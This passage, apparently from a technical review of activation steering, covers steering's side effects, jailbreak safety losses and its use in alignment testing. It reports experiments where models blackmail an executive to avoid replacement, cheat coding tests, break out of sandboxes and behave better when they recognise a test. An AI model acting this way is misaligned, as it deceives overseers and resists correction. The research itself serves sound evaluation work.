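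There is less evidence that better data would help. More pairs of the same kind would hardly help, because about 150 were enough to determine the vector's direction on most datasets. New prompt formats didn't help either. But nobody in these studies rewrote the questions themselves, and splitting a mixed dataset into narrower behaviours might well work.

Of the three replies, the one about non-linear methods is the least settled. If the best direction differs between inputs, a method that chooses a direction for each input should do better than a constant vector. Braun and colleagues tested only constant vectors and say they are unsure whether their results extend to more flexible methods. Flexible methods also have more parameters to learn from the same few hundred pairs, so they could fit the training inputs but have the opposite of the intended effect on others. A test would compare $R$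 for the two kinds of method on new inputs, at the same average effect.

A simpler remedy is to leave the signal off where it does harm. In the opening example, switching it off on claims 7 to 10 would raise the average effect from 1.1 to 1.6 and the number of correct answers from five to seven. However, it is difficult to recognise such inputs in advance. Tan's results suggest that the answer format would help identify them on some datasets but not on others.

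### What a check before use can predict

A developer can calculate $C$ and $d'$ from the training pairs before running any steering test, then drop or rework the behaviours that score worst. Neither number identifies the inputs on which steering will have the opposite effect, or has a known threshold above which a vector is safe. Braun's evidence is also correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions on one model.

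A similar check exists for SAE features, which have no contrast pairs. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares each feature's direction with that of its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. In the most favourable condition, on a 9-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two directions had a rank correlation with steerability of 0.49 in absolute value, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. How often features are active together did not reliably predict steerability.

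So the check can save a developer from testing hopeless candidates, but the developer still has to count reversals on new inputs to see whether a signal stays within the limit. If none of 60 randomly chosen inputs reverses, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true share of inputs that reverse is below 5%. Even one reversal among the 60 removes that assurance. The developer has to repeat the count for every topic, wording and model in the specification.

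## What else a control signal changes

A sycophancy signal can stay within its limit on reversed inputs and still make the model worse at arithmetic, more long-winded or easier to mislead. No list of protected properties can cover everything a model does, so which side effects the developer catches depends heavily on which properties they pick and how hard the tests are.

### General, control and robust specificity

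Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three parts, all of which apply to the sycophancy signal.

| Part | What has to survive | For the sycophancy signal |
|---|---|---|
| General specificity | Abilities unrelated to the target | Fluent writing, general knowledge, arithmetic |
| Control specificity | Behaviours close to the target that should stay the same | Agreement with true claims |
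| Robust specificity | Those close behaviours when the inputs change or someone attacks them | Agreement with true claims that sound unlikely, or that come from a hostile user |

("Control" here has the sense of a controlled variable and has nothing to do with control signals.)

Robust specificity is different from ordinary generalisation. If the signal still reduces agreement with false claims in a new setting, its intended effect has generalised. But the model may also have stopped agreeing with true claims there, which only a separate test would show. For example, Buchan's vector reduced agreement with established facts far more under a neutral prompt than under a casual one.

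Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight checked fluency or benchmark accuracy, two at least partly checked a closely related behaviour, and none checked that behaviour under changed inputs.

### Overrefusal and misleading passages

In their first experiment, they tried to reduce overrefusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted to preserve a closely related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. To test robust specificity, they put jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals) in front of the harmful requests.

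They tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four add a vector obtained from a difference in means, a linear probe, training on the desired answers, or a rank-1 trained intervention. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, starts with a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts some of its overlap with a direction for justified refusals, and removes the result from the activations. For the added vectors, they chose the dose that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones.

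The table gives the results for the difference in means. Safety scores are out of 100 and come from a separate model that detects harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
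| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The other methods followed much the same pattern. General specificity mostly held, with one clear exception on Qwen, where the vector trained on desired answers lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test by 29 points. Safety against jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points across all methods and models. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering for other behaviours can weaken a model's refusals, though it can also strengthen them.

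Control specificity was less well preserved than Goyal and Daumé's summary suggests. They treat it as largely preserved because most of the losses were not statistically significant. The 4-point loss on Llama-3.1-8B was not significant, but it would still violate a specification that allows a loss of at most 3 points. The loss on Llama-3.2-3B was 8 points.

The second experiment steered models to answer from a passage in the prompt rather than from what they learned in training. For example, the model learned that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship. If the passage says Duke won, the steered model should answer "Duke". It should still answer "Arkansas" if there is no passage or if the passage is a distraction, such as a sentence about who won in 1996.

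On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in means raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 55% to 80%. Accuracy barely changed without a passage, from 42% to 40%, but fell from 25% to 4% with a distracting one. Every method reduced accuracy with a distracting passage by between 10 and 25 points on every model. This is less surprising than the jailbreak result, because a signal that makes a model rely on whatever passage it gets will also make it rely on irrelevant ones.

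### Why the protection failed under attack

Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations at the last token of each request. Harmful requests that began with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did.

Suppose each request's activation lies on a line from harmless to harmful, the model refuses any request whose activation is above 3, and the vector lowers every activation by 2.

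| Request | Position before | Position after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 4 | 2 | Answered, as intended |
| Harmful | 9 | 7 | Still refused |
| Harmful, disguised by a jailbreak | 4.5 | 2.5 | Answered by mistake |

A developer who tests only plain harmful requests will find no damage, because those requests started far above the threshold. The disguised request started near it, where the vector is meant to have its effect.

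The sycophancy signal has the same weakness. Few models would deny that Paris is in France after a small push towards disagreement, but the same push could make a model reject "Bananas are berries", which is botanically true even though it sounds wrong. A test of agreement with true claims should therefore include many surprising ones.

Adding harmful requests with refusals to the training examples did not help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in means lost 28 points against jailbreaks either way. It is a constant vector that moves every input by the same amount, so no choice of training examples can make it leave disguised harmful requests unaffected.

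The plots show only the two main directions of variation, but the activations have thousands of dimensions. Some other direction might separate disguised requests from harmless ones, and a trigger could then use it. Goyal and Daumé also consider tuning the vector on known jailbreaks, but warn that this may not protect against new ones.

### The behaviour–capability frontier

A loss that is not statistically significant may still be large, because a small test can miss it. Raj therefore allows a dose only if the data show that the model's other abilities are unlikely to lose more than the budget. For each budget, the procedure finds the strongest effect on behaviour that an allowed dose can produce. Raj calls these limits the behaviour–capability frontier.

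1. Choose the layer where steering has the largest effect on the target behaviour, ignoring everything else.
2. At that layer, run the protected benchmarks at each dose and calculate the change in accuracy from the unsteered model. Raj protects MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (how everyday situations continue).
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for each change. Raj redraws the benchmark questions at random 10,000 times, with repeats, and takes a value that nearly all of the redrawn changes exceed.
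4. Allow a dose only if the worst of the three bounds is within the budget.
5. Of the allowed doses, which always include zero, choose the one with the largest effect on behaviour, and freeze it.
6. Test the frozen dose on new behaviour questions and new benchmark questions, without going back to change anything.

In symbols, a coefficient $\alpha$ is allowed at budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon,$$

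where $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower confidence bound for benchmark $k$.

Suppose a developer tries four doses of the sycophancy signal. The benchmark columns show the measured change in percentage points, with the lower bound in brackets.

| Coefficient | Rise in disagreement with false claims | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Worst bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.1 (−1.1) | +0.2 (−0.8) | −0.2 (−1.0) | −1.1 |
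| 1 | 9 | −0.6 (−1.8) | −0.3 (−1.4) | −1.2 (−2.4) | −2.4 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −1.2 (−2.5) | −0.9 (−2.1) | −2.3 (−3.8) | −3.8 |
| 2 | 15 | −2.8 (−4.4) | −1.9 (−3.3) | −4.1 (−5.9) | −5.9 |

With a budget of 3 points, the developer has to choose a coefficient of 1. At a coefficient of 1.5, all three measured losses are below 3 points, but the true loss on HellaSwag could plausibly be as high as 3.8. A budget of 5 points would allow a coefficient of 1.5, while a budget of 1 point would require leaving the signal off.

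### How many signals survived

Raj applied the procedure to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gives 56 cases. A signal passed if its effect on behaviour was still reliably positive on new questions and all three benchmarks stayed within budget.

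| Budget | Cases with a non-zero dose | Survived both tests | Share of non-zero doses that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

These percentages exclude the cases where the procedure kept the signal off. At a budget of 1 point, only 16% of all 56 cases produced a surviving signal. The signals that failed did so mainly on the benchmarks, since 23 of the 24 signals kept their effect on behaviour but only 9 stayed within budget.

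The survival rate is low partly because the benchmarks are small. Suppose steering corrects 3% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark and makes another 3% wrong, so the true loss is zero. The standard error of the measured change is then √0.06/√1,500, or 0.63 points, which puts the lower confidence bound at least a point below the measured change. A harmless signal would therefore often fail a 1-point budget. Raj accepts that statistical uncertainty may partly explain the low survival rate at this budget.

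The final test can also fail signals whose true loss is well within the budget. Suppose a signal has a true loss of 1.8 points on one benchmark, and its lower bound typically lies 1.2 points below the measured change. Its bound is then −3 on average, so it would fail a 3-point budget on about half of all new samples. The procedure tends to pick doses near the limit because they have the largest effects, so the survival rates probably understate how many signals stayed within budget on the protected benchmarks.

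### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Results were worse on the unprotected tests. At the doses chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next word less well, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia text. This increase was closely related to the dose (rank correlation 0.82). The mathematics figure is less certain because it comes from 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 individual losses were statistically clear.

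Goyal and Daumé found hardly any loss of accuracy on GSM8K for most of their vectors, probably because they steered at a single token position, whereas Raj steered at every token of the answer. A small disturbance repeated over a long calculation has many chances to cause a mistake. Benchmarks where the model only chooses between given answers, such as Raj's three, cannot reveal this effect.

Free-form answers showed other problems. Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of its 24 answers when steered away from refusal, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Steering in either direction raised the average hallucination score for the four models from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering worked much better for sycophancy, with average scores of 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up.

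### Entangled behaviours

Knowledge benchmarks may also miss damage. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used five methods to steer three models towards harmful answers, away from hallucination and away from bias. It then measured the effects on 17 datasets covering seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity (honesty and factual accuracy) and normative judgment (moral and political questions).

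They call unintended changes entanglement and measure them with

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y'_d - y_d)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the unsteered and steered scores on dataset $d$, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the area being steered. Suppose one score rises by 4 points and another falls by 4. $E$ is then 4, while a signed average, like the one in SteerScope, would be zero. $E$ therefore counts improvements as entanglement too. That suits political views, where a shift in either direction is unwanted, but it makes the measure less useful for deciding whether a signal did harm.

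Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Entanglement in the worst-affected area was above 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% on the other two models. Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% throughout. The social behaviours were sycophancy, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. The worst single loss among them was 76%, so a signal for something else could undo the effect of the sycophancy signal.

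The side effects were hard to predict. Steering the models not to contradict the prompt moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Two methods meant to make Llama invent fewer facts had opposite effects on how often it contradicted the prompt. Making the models comply with harmful requests greatly increased Llama's bias but hardly changed Qwen's.

The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across three sizes of Qwen, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so tests on a small model may help in choosing a method for a larger one. However, all the models were small, and the side effects depended on the model family.

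### Forecasting side effects

Nobody can test every behaviour for every candidate signal, so a way to forecast side effects would be valuable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, published in August 2026, began by measuring the effects it aimed to predict. The researchers steered each of 67 behaviours in three models at five doses, collected about 128,000 answers per model, and had a judge model score every answer for all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they calculated how much the score for one changed as they raised the dose for the other.

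In each model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours responded reliably to their own steering vectors. Steering one of these had significant side effects on 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the largest were more than a point. On Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points.

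About 64% of the variation in these effects was in how elaborate the answers were. Many signals either made answers more elaborate, with more examples, suggestions and background, or made them more terse. A developer testing a new signal should probably check for this change first.

The forecast itself needs no steered text. It has four inputs:

- the steering direction $v_i$ for the behaviour to be steered
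- one to two thousand ordinary answers, with their activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on
- a linear probe $r_j$ for each other behaviour, trained to predict the judge's scores from the later activations
- a matrix $W$, called the propagation map, trained to predict the later activations from the earlier ones

The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

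$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

The matrix $W$ maps the push to its effect at the later layer, where the other behaviour's probe measures how much of that behaviour the effect contains. Suppose the directions for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $W$ maps them to (1, 1) and (0, 1). The probes are (2, −1) for A and (0, 1) for B. Steering A should then change B by 0 + 1 = 1, and steering B should change A by 0 − 1 = −1.

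Real behaviours can show the same asymmetry. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

### How good the forecasts are

The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

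That is better than guessing, but the plain cosine between steering directions was right 66–75% of the time in the same test, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically clear on any of the three models. The new method was better at ranking all the side effects of a new signal. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Repeating the measurements would give a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the pattern remains unpredicted.

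The size of an effect was harder to forecast than its direction. The top tenth of effects as ranked by the method included only about a fifth of the effects that were actually largest. A list of the behaviours that usually change most, whatever the signal, predicted the largest effects better, but making that list requires the 128,000 steered answers that the forecast is meant to avoid.

Most of the error came from the probes, since replacing the predicted activations with the real ones from a steered model improved the forecasts only modestly on the Gemma models and not at all on Qwen. The main results also leave out 21 to 30 of the 67 behaviours because their probes were too unreliable. The judge's scores are uncertain too, because a human rater's rankings matched them closely on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

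A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but it would be a mistake to skip testing any of them because of it.

### Why overlapping directions are a poor guide

The cosine between two steering directions only weakly predicted interference in Raj's test of 1,176 combinations of model, layer and pair of behaviours, all at the same relative dose. Its rank correlation with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank. Ignoring the signs, the correlation was 0.04, so directions that overlapped more did not tend to have larger effects on each other.

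One reason is that cosine is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of A on B as of B on A. In the example, the two steering directions are at right angles, so their cosine predicts no effect either way, but the real effects are 1 and −1. A steering direction describes how to push the model towards a behaviour. The side effect also depends on how later layers respond to that push, which can involve quite different directions.

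The size of the effects also depends on the layer. In Raj's tests, the average size peaked about 42% of the way through the model, at 0.036 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. At the other six depths, it was between 0.006 and 0.016.

Refusal is the most contested case. Li and colleagues attribute changes in refusal to overlap between steering vectors and the subspace that represents refusal. *Forecasting Side Effects* found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal in any of the three models. These findings may be compatible, because a subspace can contain several directions and a single cosine measures overlap with only one. Li and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, whereas the forecasting study tested ordinary and borderline requests. Either way, a low cosine with the refusal direction is weak evidence that a signal is safe.

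Partial orthogonalisation, which subtracts the overlap with justified refusals, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. On all four models, it lost less safety against jailbreaks than the difference in means, but the losses were still between 9 and 25 points.

### Using two signals together

Interference becomes a practical problem when a developer wants two signals at once. Suppose one unit of the sycophancy signal raises disagreement with false claims by 10 points and lowers thoroughness by 4. One unit of a second signal raises thoroughness by 8 points and disagreement by 2. If the effects simply add up, the developer can raise disagreement by 10 without losing thoroughness by solving

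$$10a + 2b = 10, \qquad -4a + 8b = 0,$$

which gives doses of about 0.91 and 0.45.

The calculation needs measured effects in both directions, since neither can replace the other. It also assumes that the second signal works the same way when the first is already on. The forecasting study found effects close to proportional to the dose within the ranges it used, which is mildly encouraging. But that study, like Raj's and Siu's, steered one behaviour at a time, so the combined signal would need its own tests.

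### Limiting the change in the output

Another approach is to reject any signal that changes the output too much where it should change nothing. Siu and colleagues discard candidate settings that cause a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering for harmfulness and hallucination was at least as effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter is worth having, but the entanglement in social behaviours and normative judgment appeared in experiments that already used it.

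An average can hide rare but serious changes. If a signal causes a KL divergence of 5 on one prompt in 100 and none on the others, the average is 0.05, which passes the filter. The filter also covers only the prompts the developer runs it on. Goyal and Daumé's overrefusal vectors mostly left fluency and benchmark scores intact but removed much of the model's protection against jailbreaks, so they might well have passed a filter based on ordinary instructions.

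Conditional steering did better in some cases. For harmfulness, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its entanglement was closer to that of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the trigger's threshold. With conditional steering against hallucination, Llama still became more biased and gave worse answers to moral questions.

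*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) limits the change inside the network instead. Adding a vector treats changes in all directions as equally harmful. The paper's method looks for the new activation that has the intended effect with the least expected disturbance to other features, giving more weight to changes in directions where activations are usually large.

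In a simplified case, suppose the model's tendency to disagree is the sum of two coordinates, and the developer wants to raise it by 5. The penalty for a change is the sum of the squared changes in the two coordinates, weighted by 4 and 1. Adding 2.5 to each coordinate gives a penalty of 4 × 2.5² + 2.5² = 31.25. Adding 1 to the first and 4 to the second also raises the sum by 5, with a penalty of 4 × 1² + 4² = 20.

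Nguyen and colleagues report more precise control and less damage to unrelated tasks, which is an improvement in general specificity. But their weights come from average activations, and agreement with true claims may depend on a direction in which activations hardly vary. The method would then give little weight to a change in that direction.

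## Steering in developers' own tests, and models that notice it

A developer who catches a model cheating on coding tasks may find that some internal direction is unusually active just before it cheats. To test whether the direction contributes to the cheating or is only correlated with it, the developer can add or subtract the direction and count how often the model cheats. The developer doesn't intend to ship this signal, so damage to the model's arithmetic or style matters less than usual, as long as it doesn't affect the count.

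### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a 2026 study in which researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters experience each emotion. They ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted one vector for each emotion. The emotion words are labels for these vectors, and Anthropic says the study doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Critics still accused the company of heavy anthropomorphism, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*.

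In the prompts for one check, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose increased from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the reading along the "afraid" vector rose and the reading along the "calm" vector fell. Only the number changed between prompts, so the vectors can't merely be responding to emotional vocabulary.

In the main experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

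The fall in blackmail is weaker evidence than the rise. Blackmail takes some planning, so any disturbance that made the model less coherent might reduce it. Subtracting "calm" is a useful check, because a general disturbance should have much the same effect whether "calm" is added or subtracted. In the blackmail scenarios, subtracting it produced particularly extreme replies, including one that presented blackmail as the only alternative to death. A second experiment used coding tasks that the model could pass only by exploiting a weakness in the tests. Adding "calm" reduced this cheating and subtracting it increased it, which a general disturbance would not explain.

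The "angry" vector increased blackmail at a moderate dose. At a high dose, the model instead told the entire company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A developer who counted only blackmail would see the rate fall again and might conclude that the larger dose was safer.

The steered model's text did not reliably reveal the vectors' influence either. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced cheating accompanied by outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the vectors themselves as an early warning.

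The vectors may represent more than their names suggest. Desperate characters in fiction probably break more rules than calm ones do, and extracting a vector from many stories would preserve that difference. Part of the "desperate" vector may therefore represent drastic action, whatever the emotion behind it. The experiment also shows that extra activity along the vector can cause blackmail, but not that the model's ordinary activity along it caused the original 22% rate. A developer could test that by removing the vector's component from unsteered runs and measuring how far the rate fell.

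### Steering against recognition of a test

The most important use of this method is to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying network, also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The lower rate could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

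Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes an attempt to separate the two. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent or support recognition of a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fantasy / fiction". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers steered against each vector at every token.

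The main test set was 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

| Evaluation | Unsteered model voices suspicion | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
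| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

All the vectors reduced voiced suspicion on the honeypots. As a comparison, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced suspicion less and produced no misaligned actions. If the researchers tested each random feature on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses, so chance is a poor explanation for a rate of 8 or 9%. Chance could easily explain a rate of 1%, which is a single response. The comparison is also less exact for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the random features did not match their varying lengths.

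Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 took fewer misaligned actions on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11%). On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour but not all of it. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering, and in some cases its rate on the honeypots exceeded Sonnet 4's.

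The researchers also steered the model during longer audits, in which another model improvises a scenario over many turns. Several vectors increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In most cases the model complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. In one transcript, the steered model wrote that a dataset was off limits and then trained on it anyway, so at least in that case, steering had not removed the information that the action broke a rule.

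Later models show similar but smaller effects. Steering Claude Opus 4.6 against recognising tests modestly increased its cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behaviour.

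The choice of comparison vectors is itself disputed. gentic.news describes a replication on GLM-5, an openly released model, in which semantically unrelated vectors apparently affected the model's behaviour. This second-hand account should carry little weight on its own. But if unrelated vectors often change misaligned behaviour, ten random features may be too few to show the effect of an ordinary disturbance.

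### From the altered model to the unaltered one

Suppose a steered model deletes the evidence in 8% of honeypots. To conclude that the unsteered model would do the same in real use, the developer has to assume that steering puts the model in the state it would be in if the situation were real, at least in every respect that affects its choice.

The assumption can fail in either direction. In a simple case, the model takes the harmful action if its temptation is greater than the sum of its recognition of a test and its recognition of harm. In real use, recognition of a test is 0.

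| | Vector also reduces recognition of harm | Vector removes only half of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 4 | 4 |
| Recognition of a test | 3 | 3 |
| Recognition of harm | 5 | 3 |
| Score in the test, unsteered | −4 | −2 |
| Score in real use | −1 | +1 |
| Score in the test, steered | +1.25 | −0.5 |

In the first case, the vector points along (0.8, 0.6), so removing 3 units of test recognition also removes 2.25 units of harm recognition. The steered model takes a harmful action that the ordinary model would not take in real use. In the second case, the steered model behaves well, but the ordinary model would not.

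Anthropic considered the first possibility for Sonnet 4.5 and thought it unlikely, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to encode ethics. The Opus 4.6 card raises a harder version, in which suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. That suspicion would then also be present in real use, and steering would remove a safeguard that users normally have. Mowshowitz thinks this should not be very difficult to test. His reading of the card also suggests the second kind of failure, since steering reduced the model's voiced suspicion more than its unvoiced recognition of tests.

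Measurements on the unsteered model provide a partial check. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, activity on four of the features weakly predicted which responses were misaligned. The features therefore seem to have some effect on ordinary behaviour, though most of the variation has other causes.

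A stricter check needs a model whose behaviour in real use is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation. If steering makes such a model behave during a test as it was trained to behave in deployment, the method has passed on a case with a known answer. The method could still fail on a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because that recognition might be spread over many more directions.

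Claude Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion of being tested than its recent predecessors. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic supplemented steering with pilot deployments inside the company and with sandboxes it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card still underestimates the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among its limitations.

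### Whether a model can report an added vector

Steering tests would have a further problem if the model could detect the steering, because a vector meant to hide the test might give the model a clue that it is being tested. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025) tested Claude models for this ability using concept injection. The researcher adds a vector for some concept, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

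A model's report of an injected vector is evidence only if the model usually says no when nothing was injected. Suppose a model reports an injection in 30 of 100 trials with a vector. Those reports are uninformative if it also reports an injection in 30 of 100 trials without one, but informative if it reports none in those trials, even though it missed 70 injections. Claude Opus 4.1 never gave a false alarm, but some "helpful-only" models, which developers train to help without the usual refusals, did.

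The model detected injected concepts only within a range of strengths, which varied by concept. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked most often. At high strengths, the concept dominated the output and the model no longer reported anything useful. With vectors added in later layers, the model sometimes noticed only after it had started talking about the concept. In one trial it denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheatres, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

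That trial suggests a mundane explanation: the model infers from its own odd text that something is wrong. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules this out in its experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by applying the vector only while the model processes earlier text, so the model writes nothing during steering. The model can still detect the injection because its attention heads can use what it computed at the earlier tokens after steering stops.

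*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that openly released models detected injected vectors at moderate rates, with no false alarms across varied prompts. Another mundane explanation, that some vectors simply promote affirmative answers such as "yes", did not account for these detections. The paper traced detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features support a default answer of no, and "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection suppress the gates.

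For example, suppose the gate has the value max(0, 3 − e), where e is the total evidence, and the model answers no while the gate is above zero. A push that produces 1 unit of evidence leaves the gate at 2, so the model denies the injection. A push that produces 4 units lowers the gate to 0, so the model reports the injection. In the real models, the evidence grew with the size of the disturbance along many different directions. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, lacked this circuit.

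The mechanism responds to a disturbance regardless of which concept caused it, and naming the concept depends on largely separate features in later layers. This fits the critical replication *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which ran 61,575 injection trials on a Qwen model and 26,272 on a Llama model in its first two experiments. The paper scores detection separately from identification, so a "yes" followed by the wrong concept counts only as a detection. This distinction matters to developers because a model that detects only that something is off has no basis for distinguishing a safety signal from an attack, or for choosing what to cancel.

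### Models that return to the task while still steered

None of these experiments tested whether the model does anything to counter the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover partway through an answer. They asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding the direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every token. They set the steering strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

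In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered with a feature for body positions and began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering vector was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. The 70-billion-parameter model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in about half of these, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering caused them. Directions made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not peculiar to SAE features. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude cases where a model drifted back to the subject without saying so.

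Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated steering strength, where the answer went off topic but the model could still write coherently. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the recovery rate to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether a model has to detect the vector to restart. They took the openings of steered answers that had later recovered and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the vector makes recovery harder.

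What happens after the restart is more contested. The researchers compared three kinds of text written under steering, scoring only the continuation.

| Text under steering | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic opening of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

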